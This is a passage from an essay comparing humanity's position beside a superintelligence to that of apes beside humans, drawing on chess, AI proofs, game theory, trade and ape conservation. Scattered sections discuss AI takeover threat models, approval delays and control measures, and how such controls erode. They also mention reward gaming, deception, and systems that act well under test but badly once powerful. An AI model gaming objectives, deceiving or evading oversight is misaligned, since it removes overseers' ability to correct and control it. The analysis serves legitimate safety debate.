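In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "uncontainable" for us if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. This happens whenever an agent is better than we are at something complicated. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

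That argument is close to a proof, and it applies to gaps much smaller than the one between apes and humans, since a club player cannot fully predict a slightly stronger one. However, it applies only in domains that are rich enough. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Being unpredictable also does not make an agent superior. As Yudkowsky notes, a program that searches among options people rarely consider may surprise them while being less competent overall.

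People can also predict that a better player will win without being able to predict its moves. Someone who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will beat a beginner. Knowing an agent's goal and how good it is at achieving it is often enough for this sort of prediction.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure could tell, for every possible program, whether it would harm people, because such a procedure could also tell whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. Fox reexamined the reasoning and found that Rice's theorem, the standard tool for such results, cannot in general show whether such traits of machines are decidable. Even where the impossibility holds, it applies to a single procedure that works for all machines. An engineer usually wants to know about one machine and may be able to prove something about it, particularly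 after designing it with the proof in mind.

Yudkowsky also describes "strong" uncontainability, in which an agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in ways we could not recognise beforehand as solutions. One example is his air conditioner, which someone in 1517 would not recognise as a way to cool a room. It compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then becomes very cold as it expands, and cools the room. In an earlier version of the example, a person in the eleventh century would see the point of running river water over a surface in the house, but not the point of a drawing of a compressor. The reply to Chollet that MIRI published adds that the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger.

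Yudkowsky's example works only because nobody explains the drawing or switches the machine on. Leonardo da Vinci was still alive in 1517, and a visitor could presumably have taught him the principle in an afternoon with a bicycle pump, which warms up as it compresses air. A chimpanzee could never learn the principle, because it lacks the ability to understand the facts that Leonardo was only missing. The example does show that people might fail to recognise a superintelligence's plan in time, especially if it did not want to explain itself.

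### Whether humans can explain anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone could explain. His argument draws on the fact that any ordinary computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another computer can run. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a person with pencil and paper could carry it out too. The only differences left are in speed and memory, and people can make up for both by using computers. On this view, becoming a universal explainer is a threshold that humans have crossed and apes have not, and there is no further one for a superintelligence to cross.

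The argument depends a great deal on "given enough time and memory". *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess program that can play like a grandmaster and has 270 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a modern language model. To evaluate one position, the program uses nearly all of these numbers in at least one multiplication each. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than eight years to do the same.

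After those eight years, the person would know the program's evaluation of the position but not the reasons for it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. The man carries out the whole procedure without understanding any Chinese.

Deutsch thinks people understand the world by guessing at explanations and criticising them, not just by carrying out steps. If so, the universality of computers doesn't show that humans can understand everything, because being able to run every program is different from being able to come up with or grasp every explanation. The remaining evidence is that people have explained a huge range of things that once looked hopeless, and have found nothing they can prove they will never explain. That record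 is impressive, but a mind that couldn't understand some things might have one just like it.

Using paper as extra memory helps only if a person can divide an explanation into parts small enough to think about. People do this constantly. Nobody holds an entire airliner in mind, but one engineer understands the wing and another the engine. If a thousand factors in a disease all affected one another and could not be summarised, a complete description might still baffle every reader.

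In *The end of science*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis distinguish two meanings of "baffled". A person can lack an accurate scientific description of something, or lack an intuitive feel for what the description means. The three say that the "new mysterians", McGinn and others who share his view, confuse the two. Physicists can calculate some properties of the electron to about a dozen digits, yet hardly anyone can picture what an electron is doing. If understanding requires that picture, humans reached their limit a century ago and have continued to do science since.

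They also distinguish the limits of a brain on its own from those of a brain with tools. Tools can be combined. For example, writing makes algebra practical, a computer program can use the algebra, and the program can draw a graph that a person understands at a glance. McGinn compares rats, monkeys and humans by their brains alone, so he leaves out the tools that have recently done most to extend human understanding.

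Vinding draws on two other writers for a more modest argument than Deutsch's. The economist Robin Hanson was responding to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. People can think abstractly and have whole sciences of minds, from animal behaviour to computer science. Hanson therefore expects us to understand a good deal about minds much more capable than ours.

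The writer Ramez Naam illustrates this with a "Matrioshka brain", an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. People can already work out some of its limits. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A Matrioshka brain around the Sun, running at room temperature, could therefore erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. If it sent a message to another Matrioshka brain four light years away, a reply would take at least eight years. Naam also expects different parts of such a computer to compete for its resources, in ways that game theory and evolutionary theory would partly describe.

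No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about humans, so Hanson and Naam have found a real difference between the two cases. But the knowledge is very general. An economist can be sure that a company has to cover its costs and still have no idea what it will launch next year.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Board games let researchers test whether people can learn ideas from a mind that is better than theirs, at least in one narrow domain. AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from its network's activity. Human concepts are not represented equally well throughout such programs. In the grandmaster-level program that Lomasov and colleagues examined, the early stages of processing represent ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but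 accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper stages, which drive its strong play.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach people those ideas. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. If a pattern in the network's activity was consistently stronger in the preferred line, they treated it as a possible concept. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than human games did.

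The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
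|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which the weakened king made worthwhile. Before the lesson, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles about the concept behind this plan. Afterwards, he solved two of four new ones. He called another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural", but he could explain which squares the key move protected and what it prepared.

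The study is small, and it had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the later puzzles without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the pupils may have improved partly because they had learned to look for odd moves. The reported standard error of 0.12 also looks too small. Scores rose by an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but they went up on eight concepts, went down on two and did not change on three. With that pattern, the standard error of the average cannot be much below 0.3. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation at 0.3, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

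How the researchers chose the concepts matters more for the ape comparison. They tested which concepts the weaker program already had and which it could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest. Many of the discarded patterns were probably familiar or useless, but a concept that was too hard to learn from examples would also never have reached the grandmasters. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

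Go players have had longer to learn from machines. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 astonished the commentators, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings. People are still far weaker than the programs, so they have been learning from an opponent whose moves they can't predict.

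### The AI proofs of 2026

People can check a mathematical result without understanding it, and several proofs that AI produced in 2026 show how large that gap can be. One concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a polynomial formula turning one list of numbers into another of the same length is reversible near every point, it is reversible altogether. On July 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced three formulas, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, that contradict the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program the same day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

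A patient student could confirm it too. The student would calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere and so guarantees that the formulas are reversible locally. The student would then put in three different lists of numbers and get the same answer each time. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why finding the formulas was so much harder in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The formulas have degree seven, so 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out, but three polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

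By the next day mathematicians had a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) could have come from multiplying a quadratic by x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. Someone who sees only the product can't tell which, so the multiplication is not reversible globally. But if someone who knows the original pair changes it very slightly, the roots hardly move, and it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

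The last step is to restrict the pairs of polynomials to a three-dimensional set and show that this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. People understood most of the counterexample within a day, even though it had first looked like what Tao calls a "massive miracle".

The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones, shows that a community can understand something that an individual does not. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. But UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considered the proof correct without fully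 understanding it himself, which is the position most scientists are in with most of science.

So far nobody understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. It consists of 17.4 million lines of code in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At 20 pages a day, one mathematician would need about 50 working years to read it.

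Yet people know that the proof is correct. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every logical step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written that checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. People also had to make sure that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which they could do because experts had already agreed on a definition in Lean. Humans can therefore check this result with great confidence, but they can't follow the reasons for it. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Tao as saying "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it.

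This is the best example so far of something like the ape's position, but the proof is only two weeks old and may get much shorter. In October OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that within a few weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł had reduced the argument to half a page. If the 250,000 pages shrank in the same proportion, about 2,500 would remain. People have handled longer proofs without AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and tens of thousands of pages, and probably no single person has read all of it. People may also be able to understand the result through a different proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI,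 which mathematicians are still examining.

Not every proof can be shortened like this. No formula can give, for a statement of any length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no computer can do this in general. Some short statements must therefore have only enormously long proofs. A superintelligence might be able to find and use proofs that no human could read in a lifetime. That would be a limit of time and memory, which Deutsch treats as minor.

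People may also fall behind on proofs that they could understand one at a time. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once in October. If experts need a few weeks to understand each proof, and AI systems produce hundreds a month, most proofs will go unread even if none is beyond human ability.

### Where the comparison with apes holds

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and even there people need a program like Lean. Before proof-checkers were common, mathematicians could often spot a bad argument from its clumsy writing. But AI "has broken that signal", Tao told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation*, because its wrong proofs look as convincing as its right ones. In medicine, a trial can show that a drug works long before anyone knows why. Doctors used aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But nobody can run a trial of a 50-year plan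 for the world economy. People could judge it only by following the reasoning or trusting whoever proposed it.

The ape comparison is most worrying for our ability to follow a superintelligence's reasons. Because we can ask questions and learn new concepts, we could understand some of them, whereas apes understand none of ours. But we might follow only a small share of the reasoning, and we would depend on the other mind, or on tools like those used on AlphaZero, to make it teachable. We also could not predict in detail what such a mind would do, though for a more ordinary reason that already applies to chess programs. Our ability to check its results would vary by subject, from almost complete in mathematics to very poor in long-range planning.

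The comparison is weakest when it comes to understanding the general nature and limits of a more capable mind. A gorilla can take apart a snare but can't find out that the bushmeat trade exists. People facing a superintelligence would know that it was a physical system using energy to pursue something, and if they had built it, they would know a lot about how it was made. Even so, they could be unable to predict what it would do to them the following week.

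## Whether humans could keep control of their future alongside such a mind

### What happened to wild apes

The International Union for Conservation of Nature estimates that about 316,000 western gorillas were alive in 2018. There are only about 8,000 eastern gorillas. More human babies are born every day than there are gorillas in both species combined. Between 2005 and 2013, western gorillas declined by about 2.7% a year, a rate that halves a population in 25 years. Grauer's gorillas, which live in eastern Congo, fell from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s to about 6,800 after years of war. Estimates for chimpanzees range from roughly 170,000 to 300,000, and their numbers in West Africa fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014.

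Loggers and farmers cut down the forest, and the roads they build let hunters reach what remains. During the Congo wars, miners digging for coltan, an ore that goes into phones, lived partly on gorilla meat. Apes also catch human colds, which can kill them. Ebola, which people did not bring, killed about 5,000 gorillas around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003.

Hardly anyone has ever set out to reduce the number of gorillas. Hunters kill apes deliberately, but for meat or money, and loggers want timber. The apes declined mostly as a side effect of people pursuing other goals, which is close to what Russell fears from a machine with a badly specified objective.

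Mountain gorillas are the exception. In 1981 only 254 lived in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and Congo. By 2016 there were 604, and a second population in Uganda brings the total to more than 1,000. Martha Robbins and colleagues found that, over four decades, groups guarded daily by rangers and treated by vets grew by about 4% a year, while groups that got only ordinary patrols shrank slightly. Tourism helps pay for the guards and vets, with foreign visitors to Rwanda paying $1,500 each for an hour with the gorillas.

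A species can do well under the power of a more capable one, but the mountain gorillas have not regained any control. People drew the borders of their parks and could redraw them, and if tourists lost interest, there would be less money for guards. Humans in a similar position might be healthy, numerous and safe, and still have lost the autonomy at issue in the gorilla problem.

Musk's suggestion that a superintelligence might leave humans alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the forest, fits this record badly. West Africa lost most of its chimpanzees even though most people never trouble one. In the interview with Axios, Musk himself compared the jungles where apes still live to "big cages". According to 凤凰网, he also hopes that a curious AI would want to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. Human curiosity helps fund the mountain gorillas' guards, but it also led people to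 put chimpanzees into space capsules and, in the United States until 2015, into invasive medical experiments.

### Whether the cleverer species usually wins

Chimpanzees are somewhat cleverer than baboons but do not control them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards either, which sometimes kill them. The primatologist Christophe Boesch estimated in 1991 that leopards killed about one in 20 of the chimpanzees in Ivory Coast's Taï forest each year. Chimpanzees fight back in groups, but they have not driven the leopards out. The writer who started the discussion knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls everything else there. On this view, humans gained their power by crossing a threshold, and their history should not be read as one point on a trend.

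People in the discussion disagree about what the threshold was. One suggests intelligence became much more useful once a species could make weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and thinks a bow and arrow would have been enough. If every animal had natural weapons as good as a bow, a big brain might not be worth the food it needs. Another thinks shelter and stored food came first and made the weapons possible.

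If there was a threshold, the danger from AI is harder to predict, but not necessarily smaller. A system could outperform people at many tasks for years without gaining much power, just as chimpanzees gain little from being cleverer than leopards. It might then gain power quickly once it could make something people had no defence against. The fate of the Tasmanians also shows that one group can take over another's future even when both are on the same side of the threshold.

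The cleverest people rarely rule, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used this to argue against equating intelligence with power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists. This shows that intelligence is useful to rulers, but also that people can direct others cleverer than themselves. Rulers can direct physicists partly because physicists need salaries and cannot copy themselves. A ruler who distrusts one physicist can also ask another, whereas there might be nobody else competent to give a second opinion on a superintelligence's advice.

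### How the less clever side can hold its own

In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price used a game called Hawk-Dove to explain why animals that compete for food or mates so often avoid an all-out fight. A stag, for instance, will often give way to a rival.

Suppose two animals want the same territory, which is worth 4 points. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 points or losing 10 through injury, so each gets −3 on average.

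| | Side B fights | Side B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A fights** | A gets −3, B gets −3 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **Side A gives way** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Hawks do well when they are rare, because they mostly meet doves, and badly when they are common. A large population settles at 40% hawks, where both strategies earn an average of 1.2 points, so neither drives out the other.

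The same table describes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In this game, a player can benefit from giving up a choice. If side A makes it obvious that it will fight whatever happens, side B can only choose between −3 and 0, so it will give way however intelligent it is. A participant in the discussion about chimpanzees recalls that some people argued for automatic nuclear retaliation during the Cold War because a threat that would be pointless to carry out is hard to believe. In principle, people could make a similar commitment towards a superintelligence, for example by building data centres that lose power unless several officials regularly renew their permission.

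But this works only if a fight would leave the cleverer side worse off. Suppose B wins a fight with probability w. Its average gain from fighting is then 4w − 10(1 − w) points, which is positive when w exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. If B wins three fights out of four, it gains half a point on average by fighting an opponent that never backs down, and the opponent loses 6.5. A silverback gorilla charging a man with a rifle is in the opponent's position. The cleverer side may also commit first, and if both sides commit to fighting, neither can avoid the fight.

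Humans would have the most bargaining power while a machine still needed them and a conflict could still seriously harm it. If they waited until the machine could easily win a conflict, no commitment would help.

### What people have that gorillas never had

Gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and on what data. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the idea that such systems will "grow their own goals" independently of human direction. Even if that is right, a system can do harm by pursuing the goal people gave it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a harmless example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A program meant to win a boat race learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of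 finishing the race.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems like this to be more useless than dangerous in practice, because organisations try out new technology on less important jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes every order literally, but it is less convincing for a machine that behaves well during tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

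Attempts to shape someone's aims can go wrong, as they did in medieval Egypt. Its sultans bought boys and raised them as soldiers, called mamluks, who were supposed to be loyal to their master. The mamluks of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub served him until he died in 1249. A few months later they killed his son and heir, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Their training had made them loyal to him but not to his family. AI developers can examine the inside of a model, which the sultans could not do with their soldiers, but developers still understand only part of what they find.

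People can also see the danger coming. In 1987, foresight led governments to agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But foresight helps only if people act on it. Musk warns about AI while building it. According to 凤凰网, he explained this by saying that he could not stop the industry and would rather take part and try to influence it than watch. If every developer reasons this way, together they may cause a disaster they all foresaw.

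Competition does not always reward carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a specific product caused a given harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It notes that the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025, and that millions of people kept relying on it for facts once it was back online. Car regulators can take a company's licence away, and whether people can use their foresight may depend largely on whether AI gets regulators with similar powers.

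An AI system also needs electricity, chips and people to repair its hardware. This gives people some leverage, but not necessarily control. Dairy farmers depend completely on cows, but cows have no influence on how farms work because they can't agree to withhold their milk. People can organize a refusal, as they did in India, where British rule relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers, and mass refusal to cooperate helped to end it. But those who refuse have to know what to withhold and be able to endure the consequences. A hospital that had come to rely on AI could not easily switch it off for a week. And if robots could run power stations and chip factories, people would have little left to withhold.

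The AI researcher Yann LeCun trusts that having many AI systems will keep people safe. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning from the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system that tries to persuade them of something, which would protect them much as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so fast through the industry that nobody keeps a decisive lead. On the same podcast, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

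Yampolskiy's standard seems too strict, since people live safely with aircraft and reactors whose software is not perfect. It would be right only if one bug were enough to lose everything, and he and LeCun disagree about that. But LeCun's balance may not protect people either. Several armies fought over eastern Congo, and the stalemate between them did not protect the gorillas. Fighters and refugees cut trees for fuel, and armed groups controlled mines whose workers ate bushmeat. A balance between powerful parties helps a weak one only if at least one of them is willing to protect it. LeCun's assistants are supposed to protect people, so his proposal still depends on people giving AI systems the right aims.

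People have all these advantages now, before any machine has much power over them, but they could lose some later. They can retrain a model they control and refuse to build the next one. Having designed a system would help them much less once it ran the factories and had strong allies.

### Trade with a more capable partner

A superintelligence might also find it worthwhile to trade with people. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, provided that each does the work in which it has a comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it has to give up less of its other work to do that job. Suppose an AI system and a person can both write reports and visit patients at home:

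| | Reports in an hour | Home visits in an hour | Reports given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, using a robot | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a system writes reports 100 times as fast as a person and visits patients ten times as fast. The person takes an hour to do either. The system could write ten reports in the time it takes to make one visit, while the person gives up only one report by making a visit. If the system gives the person five reports for making a visit, it can write ten in the time it saves and keep five. The person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

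This does not guarantee that the person can live on the pay. Suppose the system costs $200 an hour to run and makes ten visits in that time. Each visit costs $20, so a customer might pay a person up to $20 for one. If the running cost falls to $10 an hour, the system can make a visit for $1, and nobody will pay a person more than that. A person who makes one visit an hour then earns at most $10 in a ten-hour day. If food and rent cost $30 a day, the person cannot live on the work, even though the comparative advantage has not changed. Reports also become cheaper, but that does not cover the person's food and rent. Machines might make food and housing cheaper too, unless they compete with people for land and energy.

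Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but a tractor or lorry did most jobs for less than a horse cost to feed.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict how the two sides divide the gains from trade. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. People who owned shares in the machines would still have an income, which a government could tax and redistribute. But this assumes that property rights and governments still work in people's favour, which they might not if people had lost control.

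The theory also assumes that each side can choose to be left alone. *Comparative Advantage and AI* argues that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, but that one of them might do even better "by killing the other one and taking their stuff". Native Americans traded furs with Europeans for more than two centuries and often got goods they valued, but the trade did not stop them from losing their land.

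People who expect a superintelligence to take what it wants often say that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that they have the reason wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing insects off crops or carrying glue into a crack. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace estimates that a colony could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough for the floor of a small cafeteria, and that $5 a day would be fair pay. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

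People can't force ants to clean pipes, because killing ants doesn't clean a pipe. Grace thinks the main obstacle to trade is that we can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. Even a simple deal would help both sides, such as ants leaving the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. AI systems can already talk to us, so communication would not be an obstacle. A superintelligence might have many ideas we couldn't follow, but it wouldn't need those ideas to offer us something for moving out of its way.

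Grace admits that ants can do many things people can't, while people may eventually have nothing to offer that an AI couldn't do better. Another difficulty, which the ant example obscures, is that a much stronger party may prefer to give orders even when communication makes a deal possible. People can communicate with horses, oxen and elephants well enough to put them to work, and have usually owned them. The bonobo Kanzi understood hundreds of spoken requests but still lived in an enclosure.

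### Capability, power and delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence focuses too much on an AI system's capability and should focus on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same biology as their ancestors had before modern technology, yet they can alter the planet's climate. A very capable system could likewise have very little power if people gave it few ways to act.

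Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who fear superintelligence assume a sufficiently capable system will eventually gain power, and so try to ensure that it will use that power well. They would rather stop it from gaining power. They want to give systems access only to what a task requires, monitor them while they work, stop them automatically when they pass a safety limit, and make their actions reversible where possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a medical program that doubled its skill overnight would still need approval to prescribe drugs.

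*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always gone together with the power to change the environment, and asks how people could have developed technology without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. The essay objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human-AI team. Garry Kasparov promoted such teams in chess, but from about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the speed of computers, which they think matters little in most other work. The essay answers that a lack of speed did not hold people back in predicting protein shapes, where accuracy stayed at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

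The essay is right about the teams, and a person who can only approve what the machine suggests is not much of a safeguard. But the distinction between capability and power still holds, since a program that plays perfect chess has power only over the pieces. The bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people may choose to give machines power. AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but armed forces have more power to hand over than anyone else, and in a war they would have the strongest reasons to let a machine act without waiting for permission.

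Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to study how much such waiting would slow down a more intelligent agent. The simulated agents make progress by testing ideas, only some of which are useful. An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

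β + (1 − β)r

If half the ideas are useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 has a 95% chance of picking a useful one and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the more intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in 100 is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare useful ideas are, it can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1).

When tests were quick and nobody had to approve anything, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the less intelligent one. When ten of the steps needed approval, its lead shrank to 2.8 times, mostly because both agents had to wait equally long for approval. For example, if one agent needs 90 days for a project and another needs ten, the second is nine times as fast. If both also wait 20 days for approval, they need 110 and 30 days, and the lead falls to 3.7 times. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that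 always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish, so it still beat its rivals but could not make rapid progress.

Luuk acknowledges that his argument is weaker for purely digital work, because tests there can take seconds. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", such as physical keys and rules that require several people to approve an important action. If one person makes a mistake or is tricked, the others can still refuse.

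The limit on the more intelligent agent's lead also depends on how the model defines intelligence. The limit is nine times only because Luuk gave the ordinary agent a β of 0.1, and it grows without bound as that β approaches zero. A gorilla trying to design a rifle would have a β of about zero. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about how large a lead could be if the gap were as wide as the one between humans and other great apes. The simulation better supports the claim that compulsory delays reduce whatever lead there is.

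But the delays have to remain compulsory, and Luuk's model includes no competition between developers. He notes that commercial pressure encourages companies to give AI systems more freedom to act and to weaken approval steps that slow the systems down. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if a person has to review every decision, the reviewer tends to start approving them without checking, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable. This is plausible while the systems are unreliable, but as they improve, each approval will look more like a waste of time. People could then lose control without any conflict, as one organisation after another stops checking.

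## What a gap in intelligence implies for moral status

If a far more capable mind took control, it might believe it was entitled to. Many people think it is acceptable to use apes in ways it would be wrong to use humans, because apes are less intelligent. A mind far more intelligent than humans could reason the same way about humans. The dispute is about moral status, which a being has if its interests matter morally for its own sake.

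### Nozick's beings from another galaxy

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He was sure that animals count for something. In the pages reprinted as *Constraints and Animals*, he asks whether it would be perfectly all right to snap your fingers to music if this would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows. He then describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than the animal loses, but may not sacrifice a person, however large the gain.

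Nozick thinks this gives animals too little, but he uses it to ask how far such a ranking might extend. He distinguishes three statuses:

| | May others sacrifice the being for the sake of a higher being? | For the sake of an equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1 | No | No |
| Status 2 | Yes | No |
| Status 3 | Yes | Yes |

Most people would say that humans may not be sacrificed for any other being, while animals may be sacrificed for beings at their own level or higher. Nozick wonders whether beings from another galaxy could stand to humans as people usually think humans stand to animals. Humans would then have an intermediate status, in which they may be sacrificed for higher beings but not for one another. The rules people follow among themselves cannot show whether humans have this status or the highest one, because the two differ only in what higher beings may do, and humans have never met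 any.

Anyone who thinks that apes' lower intelligence entitles humans to use them must also accept that human interests would rightly count for less than those of a more intelligent mind. Rejecting that conclusion means finding some other justification for the way humans treat apes.

### Equal consideration and the Great Ape Project

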